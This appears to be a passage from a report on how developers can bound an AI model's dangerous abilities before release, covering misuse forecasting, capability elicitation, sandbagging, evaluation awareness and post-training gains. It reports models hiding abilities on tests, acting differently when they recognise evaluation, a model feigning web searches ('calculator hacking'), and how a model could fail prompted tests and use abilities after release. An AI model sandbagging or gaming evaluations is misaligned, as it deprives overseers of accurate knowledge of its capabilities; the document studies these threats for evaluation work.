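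2. Take the ten highest probabilities and convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, predicts a nearly straight line for many kinds of data.
4. Extend the line. A thousand queries show roughly how bad the worst query in a thousand is, and the line gives an estimate for the worst in 100,000.

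They tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models and up to 100,000 machine-written queries per substance. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their settings, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were that close. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones, was less accurate.

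The forecasts for the worst query were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute errors were below 0.02 because most of the probabilities were tiny, but such large relative errors make it hard to rely on any single forecast.

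The forecasts were also too low 34% of the time. That is reasonable for a best guess, which should be too low about half the time, but a 95% upper limit should be too low at most 5% of the time. A developer who wanted a bound would have to add a large margin to the forecast.

Jones and colleagues assume that the queries users send after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. This was true in their experiments because they generated all the queries for a given substance in the same way and split them into test and deployment sets. They did not study attackers who change their approach after seeing what the model does, or users who find new uses for it. They also checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, far fewer than separate a thousand test queries from billions of real ones.

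Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to answer a request harmfully. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each harmful request, with no attempt to trick the model being tested. One request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of answering the original wording harmfully, but a 19% chance with the worst rewording. A tester who had only the original wording would almost certainly have missed the problem.

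They also improved on the single-sentence shortcut by altering the model's internal activity to make it less safe and sampling from this altered version. They then weighted each answer to correct for how much more likely the altered version was to produce it. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. By the rule of three, 500 samples from the unaltered model with no successes would only show that the rate was below about 60 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack.

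Even a better estimate depends on the prompts used to make it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers to artificial prompts. The estimates varied substantially with how the prompts were generated, and the paper warns against treating them as rates for real use. Deliberately searching for prompts that cause failures does not solve this problem, because finding one failure is different from estimating its probability, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out.

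The obvious remedy is to test on real user queries. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, replaced its reply with one from the new model, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median prediction error at a factor of 1.5, which is impressive, though these behaviours were far more common than the ones Jones and colleagues were trying to forecast.

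The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, and was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues blame this error mainly on differences between the simulation and the real product, and estimate that a perfect simulation would have kept the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked mattered less in this case, but GPT-5.4 was a fairly modest step from its predecessor.

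After GPT-5.4's release, the same team audited about 700,000 replies and found no new type of misaligned behaviour. The rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1 in 230,000 on the rate of such behaviour. The team claimed a looser limit of 1 in 35,000, because they assumed the audit might not detect a new behaviour with fewer than ten examples and allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once. They also had to assume that the audit would catch everything that appeared at least ten times. Their main evidence was that it would have caught calculator hacking before an earlier release, and they accept that one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence.

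A simulation that replays one million old conversations has only about a 10% chance of showing a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. Old conversations may also contain few requests that would bring out a new model's new abilities, and replaying more of them would not fix that.

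## Whether a test finds the ability a model already has

Premise 2 of the inability argument is that the test would have shown the dangerous ability if the tested version had it.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) says that a model *exhibits* an ability if it does well on a representative set of inputs. The model *possesses* the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do well, meaning a prompt that does not supply the ability itself. If the task is translating French words, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to answer like a professional translator, but it could not include a French dictionary. An ability is *hidden* from testers who do not know a prompt that brings it out. Premise 2 fails when the tested version has a hidden dangerous ability.

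### Sorting a model's failures

In March 2024, METR published guidelines for estimating how well a model would do with moderately more elicitation, without doing all of that work. Testers first fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffolding they have. They then read the failed runs and sort the causes of failure into three types.

| Type of failure | Meaning | Example | How to score it |
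| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious | A small fix would remove it on almost any task | A bug cuts off the task instructions | Fix it and rerun, patch it and carry on, or count the run as a success |
| Real | It has no obvious fix, and the model may be unable to learn the skill | The model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept | Try to fix it on practice tasks, then leave any failures that remain |
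| Trade-off | It is easy to fix on this task, but the fix may do harm on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of its text allowance | Treat it as spurious, or try a fix on practice tasks and treat what remains as real |

Refusals count as spurious failures because a small amount of fine-tuning will probably remove them. Suppose an agent passes 8 of 20 tasks, refuses 6, and gets stuck on difficult reasoning in the other 6. Its raw score is 40%, but a tester who counts the refusals as successes reports 70%. The extra 30 points are an estimate of part of the elicitation gap *g*, added to the measured score *s*. This estimate may be too high, since the agent could have failed some of the tasks it refused even if it had tried them, but for an upper bound it is safer to guess too high than too low.

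Sorting failures takes judgement, so a developer who wants a low score could call a fixable failure real. The guidelines therefore let a third party read the transcripts and check that the testers tried to fix the failures they had already seen on the practice tasks. If the score drops significantly after testers exclude or rerun some attempts, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. A much higher score on the practice tasks than on the test suggests that the testers have tuned the agent to the practice tasks. In METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), for example, the team improved its scaffolding on one set of tasks and measured the model on 83 others to keep the two separate.

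At the end, the testers state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR accepts that another team trying 100 strategies might find a large improvement within a week, and does not ask testers to rule this out. Even a test that follows the guidelines perfectly supports premise 2 only against known methods. METR also described its recommendations as informed guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or checked by experiment that the three types of failure behave as it expected.

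Six months later, METR's tests of OpenAI's o1-preview showed how much difference fixable failures can make. METR's tasks at the time included software engineering, cybersecurity and research. It had given GPT-4o 77 of them, each of which would take a person between a few minutes and several hours. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, published in September 2024, METR got an early version of o1-preview on 26 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September, and stopped testing on 9 September.

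With METR's basic scaffolding, o1-preview was poor at using tools and responding to feedback, and it did worse than models already public. But it seemed better than those models at making sensible plans and writing code in one step. METR then changed the scaffolding so that o1-preview advised other models and the agent chose among several options at each step. This took little work, and the new agent performed about as well as the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did with the basic scaffolding.

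Some of the new agent's ability presumably came from the models that o1-preview was advising, so the comparison is not entirely even. Still, a tester who had stopped at the basic scaffolding would have reported that OpenAI's newest model was a weak agent. The new scaffolding had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so testers could not have found the problem by checking their set-up on an older model.

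METR concluded that o1-preview had not exceeded the best public model, but that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's capabilities. METR had seen large gains from little work. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and only a small proportion seemed to reflect fundamental limits of the model. These findings are about as clear a sign as testers can get that *g* is still large.

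### When prompting is enough

METR's approach deals mainly with models that fail by accident. Redwood Research asks what a developer would have to show to also rule out other kinds of underperformance, including sandbagging. It considers prompting a helpful-only version of the model and fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task.

Prompting is cheaper, since a developer can use the same helpful-only version to test many abilities. To rely on it, the developer has to support three claims:

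1. The developer has listed the plausible reasons why the model might underperform. Apart from sandbagging, Redwood suggests a leftover aversion to harm and a habit of imitating people. Asked to fool a device that reads its internal activity, for example, a model might write what a person would say and never work out how to do it.
2. Helpful-only training has removed most of these behaviours. This is plausible for any behaviour that would also have appeared during that training. An aversion to harm probably would have, as long as the developer included some dangerous tasks.
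3. Whatever remains is unlikely. Sandbagging is the difficult case, because a model could hold back only on the few tasks that matter most and never do so during helpful-only training.

Redwood names three kinds of evidence that a model is not sandbagging. The model may be unable to think of the strategy, its scores may follow the trend set by earlier models, and it may do better on easy problems than on hard ones, as models normally do. A model that holds back on only a few tasks may also have an odd pattern of scores, while ordinary training is more likely to remove the behavior if the model holds back on many.

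In January 2025, Redwood thought that models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging, so prompting a helpful-only version would be enough. That view is harder to defend now. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) lists strategic underperformance on capability tests among the behaviours researchers have observed in models such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A few cases in constructed scenarios do not show that models sandbag reliably, but developers can no longer assume that models would not try it.

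### When testers need to train the model

If the model might plausibly be sandbagging, Redwood's alternative is to fine-tune it on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. The developer then has to argue that a model that would deliberately underperform on the test tasks would also do so on the training tasks, and that training would remove this behavior.

Both steps can fail for ordinary reasons. Suppose a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks evenly between a training set and a test set, and the model sandbags only on the task about colluding with other models. That task has a 50% chance of landing in the test set. If it does, the model will fail it, however well the training worked on everything else.

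The developer may also make the training tasks different from the test tasks on purpose. Training on the exact test task can teach the model a skill it did not have, so the result may not reflect what the original model could do. Redwood gives the example of behaving harmfully only when shown a particular date, which even GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, could probably learn to do. Using less similar tasks reduces this problem but makes it easier for a model to sandbag only on the test.

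In long answers, a model may be able to tell its own writing from a person's by detecting words it would have been unlikely to choose. In principle, it could then imitate good human examples during training and still sandbag when continuing its own text. One remedy is to splice human passages into the model's writing at irregular points, so that the model cannot predict who will write the next word.

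Human examples can also be worse than what the model would produce by itself. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did, so an agent that learned to work like the humans might do worse than before. When a model's abilities exceed human ones, the people grading or demonstrating the work may not recognise a better answer. Good examples are also expensive, so there may be too few of them. If a model sandbags only rarely, removing the habit barely improves its training score.

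Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, sorts tests by the one assumption that each most needs:

- A test with no training on the task requires that the model is not gaming it. Hubinger does not expect this to be a safe assumption for advanced models.
- A test after reinforcement learning requires that there is no *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids ever trying the strategy that would succeed. The training then has no success to reward.
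- A test after fine-tuning on examples drawn at random from the same set as the test questions requires that there is no *gradient hacking*, in which a model manipulates how training changes it.

Hubinger thinks gradient hacking would be so difficult that developers can probably trust the last kind of test until models are well beyond human ability. Redwood Research is more worried about "boring failures" such as a shortage of examples. These positions are largely compatible, because Hubinger's confidence applies when the developer has plenty of good examples that match the test, and most of Redwood's objections are reasons why the developer might not have them. A developer can write hundreds of multiple-choice questions about biology and split them at random between training and testing, but would probably struggle to find even ten good examples of a month-long attempt to evade a company's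 security.

Reinforcement learning does not need good examples, since the tester only has to recognise success. Redwood and Hubinger both think testers can often get around exploration hacking. Redwood suggests that a person could tell the model to try a particular strategy and check that it did. Hubinger suggests fine-tuning on weak examples first, then using reinforcement learning to improve on them. This should work as long as the model cannot tell which tasks people can demonstrate.

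### Experiments with hidden abilities

Researchers can check some of these arguments by hiding an ability in a model and then trying to recover it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues did this by training *password-locked models*, with about seven billion weights, to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. With the password, they could measure the models' true level of ability, which researchers never know for an ordinary model. They then tried to recover that level without the password, on tasks including coding, mathematics and multiple-choice exam questions.

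Fine-tuning on good examples worked well. On tasks with long answers, a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. The exam questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one type of problem also unlocked others, including some that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked with a different password.

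When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but stayed below their own full ability, however many examples they were trained on. This supports Redwood's concern that if human demonstrations are worse than the model, the test can underestimate the model's ability, and adding more demonstrations will not fix it. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the missing performance when the researchers could recognise good answers and the weak examples were good enough to start from. This is roughly what Hubinger proposed, and it worked at this small scale.

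*The Elicitation Game* (2025) used models whose abilities were harder to recover. As *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explains, researchers first password-lock such a model, then train it again using a method called circuit breaking. This second round of training makes the model's internal activity differ when the password is missing, so a clever prompt can recover less of the hidden ability.

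On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model, while steering (altering the model's internal activity as it runs) did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken model, so a tester who could only write prompts would have wrongly concluded that the model could not do the task. *The Elicitation Game* therefore recommends fine-tuning wherever possible. The coding result matters more for premise 2, because most of the dangerous tasks that testers care about are more like writing code than answering exam questions.

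All of these models underperform because researchers trained them to. Redwood Research points out that a model that learned to sandbag on its own might do so differently, and training might not remove that behavior as easily. In stress tests, researchers can only check whether a method recovers an ability they already know how to produce. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that this kind of fine-tuning does not help estimate what a model could gain from tools, scaffolding or a very large training run.

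### Auditors looking for sandbagging

In those experiments, the researchers knew which models had hidden abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from UK AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI, tested whether auditors could find out for themselves. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

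Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. Both were versions of Llama-3.3-70B that the red team had trained to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Cedar underperformed on many tests. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the list of tools in its prompt had the usual four-space indentation. With two spaces, it performed normally. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to make them look suspicious.

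The blue team first spent 160 hours of work reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. These were its estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
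| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tests | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

Under the rules of the game, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly without training and two with it. The probabilities it gave are probably more extreme than its real beliefs, since the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagging model. But the team still made serious mistakes. Before it could train the models, it wrote that Cedar was the only one it was confident should be deployed. It also thought Yew was almost certainly sandbagging, but Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing. The team had an identical model for comparison and knew that model was honest.

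Cedar is a problem for Redwood's argument that an odd pattern of scores would reveal a sandbagging model. It made the kinds of mistakes a weaker model makes, because it had learned them from one, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. Changing the prompt did not distinguish Cedar from honest models either, since some of them improved more than Cedar did, even when the new prompt had nothing to do with the task. The probes picked out Cedar, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

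Training on a single correct example of the test task worked much better, raising Cedar's scores above the level that the password unlocked. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking challenges, but the researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The password raised that score by only 13 points, so the training seems to have added ability as well as revealing it. Models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved too, in one case by 10 points on difficult science questions, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

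False alarms of this kind matter less to a developer who only wants an upper bound on the model's ability. The auditor has to explain why the score rose to catch a sandbagging model, but can use the higher score as a bound without explaining it. Taylor and colleagues recommend a similar approach for now, in which developers train models on the test task to remove any possible sandbagging.

But the training has to be on the right task. Training on examples from other tests raised Cedar's scores but was not reliable against selective sandbagging like Oak's. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training carried over well between types of problem, but their models held back on all of those types. Training Cedar and Oak not to refuse had no effect on either model. Taylor and colleagues suggest that such training could even cause hidden underperformance, if a model learns to do the task badly instead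 of openly refusing. This is a reason for caution about helpful-only versions of models, including Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1.

One-example training may also not work as well in harder cases. The tests had clear right answers, both sandbagging models came from the same original model, and neither reasoned about why it was holding back. A model that sandbagged in pursuit of a goal might resist training more effectively, or its written reasoning might make it easier to catch.

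### Models that can tell they are being tested

A model can hold back selectively on tests only if it can recognise them, and models are getting better at this. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes how quickly evaluation awareness became an issue for Apollo Research's tests. Claude Sonnet 3.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo compared two checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run and found evaluation awareness 2% of the time in the early one and 20.6% in the later one. Tests on an early checkpoint may therefore be less affected by awareness, but they are a poor guide to how the final version will behave when it recognises a test.

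These figures count only what models write in their reasoning. Anthropic also looked for signs of awareness in the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected organisations in April 2026. Apollo Research reports that the model showed unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time and expressed awareness in words 0.8% of the time. In a separate analysis, Anthropic translated internal activity into text and found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. The methods differ too much for the results to show a trend, but both results suggest that counting explicit remarks misses most of the awareness.

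Awareness of being tested also changes what models do. Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and measured how often it then acted covertly. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, so a tester who had left the reasoning unedited would have seen little more than half as much covert behaviour. Inserting such thoughts into other transcripts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Hobbhahn does not know why the effect was not larger, but suggests that removing the visible thoughts may leave some hidden awareness in place.

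If a model mentions the test in 20% of runs, testers cannot discard those runs and trust the other 80%, because the model may have recognized the test without writing it down. Building more realistic tests is slow and can backfire when a model has false beliefs about the world. One of Apollo's tests involved a successor to a model in OpenAI's o4-mini series, but the model being tested did not believe that anything called o4 or o5 existed, so Apollo had to change the whole scenario to make it plausible. Hobbhahn worries that any fix might only make awareness of being tested harder to detect.

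A model's ability to recognise tests is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A behaviour test can give a wrong result as soon as the model recognises it. On an ability test, a model can recognise the test and still perform as well as it can, as a student can in an exam. Recognising the test lowers the score only if something also leads the model to hold back.

A tester can also train the model on a task to find out whether it has the ability. Hubinger gives the example of training a model to set up cloud servers that train other models. If the model succeeds, the tester learns that it can do this, but not whether it would ever have chosen to, so the method doesn't work for tests of behaviour.

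A negative result from an ability test that relies on prompting alone is still weaker evidence if the model is aware that it may be in a test. Hubinger argues that a cautious model has a lasting advantage over its testers, because it can assume it is being tested until it sees evidence they could not have faked. The standard example of such evidence is the prime factors of a number too large for the testers to factor, since a model could quickly check that the factors are correct. Such a model could deliberately fail every prompted test of a dangerous ability and use the ability only after release.

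## What the developer's further training adds

Even a test that finds everything a checkpoint can do covers only that checkpoint. Premise 3 of the inability argument is that the developer's later training adds little to the dangerous ability. ARC Evals had seen GPT-4 complete three more of twelve replication tasks from one version to the next, but OpenAI had already trained both versions to follow instructions. The gain is much larger when training starts from the base model.

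### METR's study of GPT-4

In 2024, METR (formerly ARC Evals) estimated how much post-training had improved GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, and how much more outsiders could improve it. METR wanted to give developers rough figures for setting safety margins. It compared the base model with the version OpenAI first released and a June 2023 update. It excluded GPT-4 Turbo, which probably had a different base model, so that any difference would come from post-training alone.

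The models attempted 195 tasks in 12 families. The tasks included repairing a faulty server, copying a simple web game, two beginner-level hacking challenges and difficult science questions with web access. Question answering and reasoning accounted for 61% of the weight. METR did not present the set as a test of dangerous abilities.

With the same basic scaffolding, which let the model run commands and code, the base model passed 5±2% of the tasks and the June 2023 version passed 30±6% (95% confidence intervals). This gain from OpenAI's post-training was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

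METR then added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning to the agent built from the June version. In the most elaborate agent, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one. This agent passed 38±6% of the tasks. The 8-point gain was not statistically significant, but if the two error bars are treated as independent, the data are consistent with anything from no gain to a gain of about 16 points. A developer who wants an upper bound has to plan for the 16-point gain.

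METR thought it might have overstated the gap between the base model and its best agent, because it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. It had also chosen tasks at a difficulty that would separate these particular agents, and it kept some task families only if an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at least once.

The gap may also have been larger than METR measured. OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 on work closer to these tasks than to dangerous ones, which could leave more room for easy gains on the dangerous ones. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service, which offered only supervised fine-tuning, and METR had not tried obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations. It had also developed its methods on GPT-4 and then applied them to GPT-3.5 Turbo. If that lowered the older model's performance, the true difference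 between generations was smaller than measured, and post-training improved performance by more than one generation did.

METR drew two lessons from the study. The first, which has held up well, is that testers should train a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before they test it. The second is that once a developer has done this training competently, further large gains seem hard to find, although METR called this tentative and still expected "substantial headroom". This second lesson was based on what outsiders could do with the techniques of 2023 and limited access to the model, and developers soon found a training method that went well beyond what those outsiders could do.

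### Gains measured in training compute

A 25-point gain on METR's tasks is hard to compare with a 10-point gain on a mathematics test. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit for *post-training enhancements*, which are improvements to a trained model that do not repeat pretraining. The unit, *compute-equivalent gain*, is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement.

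One of their examples is a test of mathematical word problems. A small version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one that a second model, trained to check solutions, rated highest. It beat the full-sized GPT-3, which had no checker. Both versions had trained on the same amount of text, so training compute was proportional to the number of weights, and the full-sized version had used about 26 times as much. The compute-equivalent gain from the checker was therefore more than 26. Training the checker took about 0.05% of the pretraining compute, but each answer then took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

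Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. The fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The survey took its data from the papers that introduced the enhancements, and the researchers who wrote them had an incentive to pick flattering benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues did not have high confidence in any single estimate, but they thought the overall picture was informative.

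The unit also gives odd results at the extremes. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions had an estimated gain of over 3,900 at following instructions and no gain on many standard language benchmarks. A huge number may just mean that extra pretraining barely helps with that task. The measure cannot be applied to many agent tasks, including dangerous ones, because a bare model without tools cannot do them at any size. In a follow-up for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, Eli and Joel tried to estimate how quickly such gains grow over time. They concluded that the data were insufficient and that researchers should run experiments on dangerous abilities directly.

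### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2025) made an unusually clean measurement of what post-training can add. It produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero by training a finished base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it any worked examples.

For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A program scored them on whether they were correct and whether they followed the required format. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps.

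The model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when it answered each problem several times and submitted the most common answer. Its answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, which nobody had explicitly taught it to do.

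A tester who had given V3-Base one attempt at each problem would have reported a score of about 16%, and the model trained from it scored five times as high. Premise 3 fails here, at least for mathematics. Some of these reasoning habits may have come from pretraining. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reports that DeepSeek acknowledged that the text it collected from the internet could have included output from OpenAI's models or others. But the tester would still have seen only the 16% score.

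### How much training now follows pretraining

Some developers' fine-tuning now takes far more than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. The coding company Cursor built Composer 1.5 on the same pretrained model as the previous version, but scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model did. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts post-training at 85% of the total compute for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. That would be nearly six times as much compute as all the earlier training used.

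Cursor may not be typical, because it specialises in coding and built Composer 2.5 on a model pretrained by another company, Moonshot AI. But *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the same shift towards reinforcement learning among leading developers. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, so the direction of the trend is more useful than the percentages.

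SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of gains. If so, trying to bound GPT-5's abilities by testing its base model would have meant testing a model that predates OpenAI's first reasoning models. Compute is only a rough guide to ability, because a developer can use a lot of it for a small improvement. But a developer that uses most of its compute after pretraining presumably expects most of the improvement to come from that later training, and can hardly claim in a safety argument that it adds little.

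### Using the base model as a ceiling

A base model might still supply a bound in one way. Perhaps V3-Base could already solve most of the AIME problems, but only occasionally, and reinforcement learning made it do so reliably. A tester could then use the base model's best result from many attempts as a ceiling on what the final version will do in one.

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* samples succeeds. For independent attempts with success rate *p*, it is one minus the chance of *k* failures in a row:

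pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of about 92% (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶). A test with one attempt would almost certainly miss this ability, but a test with 256 attempts would probably find it.

In practice testers do not know *p*, so they draw *n* samples, count the *c* correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of *k* from those *n* would contain no correct answer:

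pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If 3 of 256 samples are correct, for example, the estimated pass@64 is 58%. Averaging over all the problems in a test gives the share that the model can be expected to solve within *k* attempts.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the original models caught up and usually overtook them. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, at several points in a training run on competition mathematics:

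| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose some solutions it used to find occasionally. They suggest this happens because the model learns only from answers it writes itself. An answer very different from what the base model would write is usually nonsense and earns no reward, so training keeps the model's answers similar to the base model's.

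The models could have guessed some AIME answers by luck, since each answer is a whole number below 1,000 and the models had up to 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school-level word problems, the base model had answered 25 of the hardest ones correctly at least once, and for 24 of those, at least one solution had sound reasoning. Results were similar on coding tests, which are harder to pass by luck.

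The base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model solved. On AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one batch of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model never solved. This exception does little to weaken the general claim that training sharpens existing ability, but it matters more when setting an upper bound on a model's ability to do a dangerous task, because that task could be the exception.

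Later work supports much of this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 word problems that a small model got wrong before a short run of reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 samples. *Select and Improve* (2026) taught some models to reason forwards through a problem, others to reason backwards, and others to choose between the two at random. With reinforcement learning, the mixed models learned which strategy suited which problem, while the single-strategy models improved for a while and then levelled off. But even the single-strategy models learned to handle problems with more steps than they could at first, which a tester would probably count as a new ability.

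Critics have argued that the training in such experiments was too short. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is a 2025 method whose developers argued that longer training can uncover strategies the base model does not reach even with extensive sampling. Judging by the batch sizes, the run in the table involved about 460,000 answers, far fewer than the roughly 5.3 million in DeepSeek's run for R1-Zero. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also found that sustained training produced a genuine but modest gain in reasoning.

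Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial training run in which both the average score and the best score out of several attempts rose during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Cursor concluded that training did more than make the model favor solutions it could already produce. This is good evidence against the claim that training never increases coverage, the range of problems a model can solve given several attempts. It does not show that the model before training would have failed with many more attempts.

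*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identified problems at the edge of what a model could solve, gave the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then used reinforcement learning to consolidate what it had learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for models from three families. This result is probably consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that *distillation*, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, adds ability at every *k* they tested. Both methods give the model new information from outside.

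Reviewers have not settled whether further training gives a model abilities that its base model lacks. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes the base model's limits as "largely unbreached", while *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also cites work in which trained models produced solutions absent from the base model. The evidence fits an account in which short training on single-answer problems mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, while longer training and outside teachers can add new abilities.

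### What the dispute means for testers

If Yue and colleagues are right about the training a developer plans to use, the base model's pass@256 would be a rough ceiling on the final version's pass@1. The ceiling holds at every stage in the table, but it is loose. It was 69% on new problems, but the trained model solved only 28% in one attempt. A developer who relied on this ceiling might have to treat a model as capable of a dangerous task because it succeeded once in 256 attempts.

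A base model that fails all 256 attempts at a task could still pose a risk, because a model with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 28% chance of failing every time. Reinforcement learning may then turn up the successes the tester missed, since a training run samples millions of answers and reinforces the ones that work. The ceiling also applies only to the trained model's first attempt. Users can try many times, and the trained model's pass@k is often far above its pass@1.

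The base model's capabilities no longer set a ceiling on the released model's if the developer also trains on a stronger model's answers or on expert demonstrations, as many do. DeepSeek used supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning to make R1, the more polished model that followed R1-Zero. A tester who wants to use the base model as a bound therefore needs to know the whole training plan in advance.

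Even pure sharpening can add a lot of risk. A novice who asks a model how to carry out a dangerous procedure usually cannot tell which of 256 answers is right. If training raises the success rate from 1% to 50%, the model has no new abilities in Yue and colleagues' sense, but it is far more useful to the novice. An expert who can check answers, or an attacker who can run a program to see whether it breaks into a computer, gains less because they could already pick out the right answer before the training.

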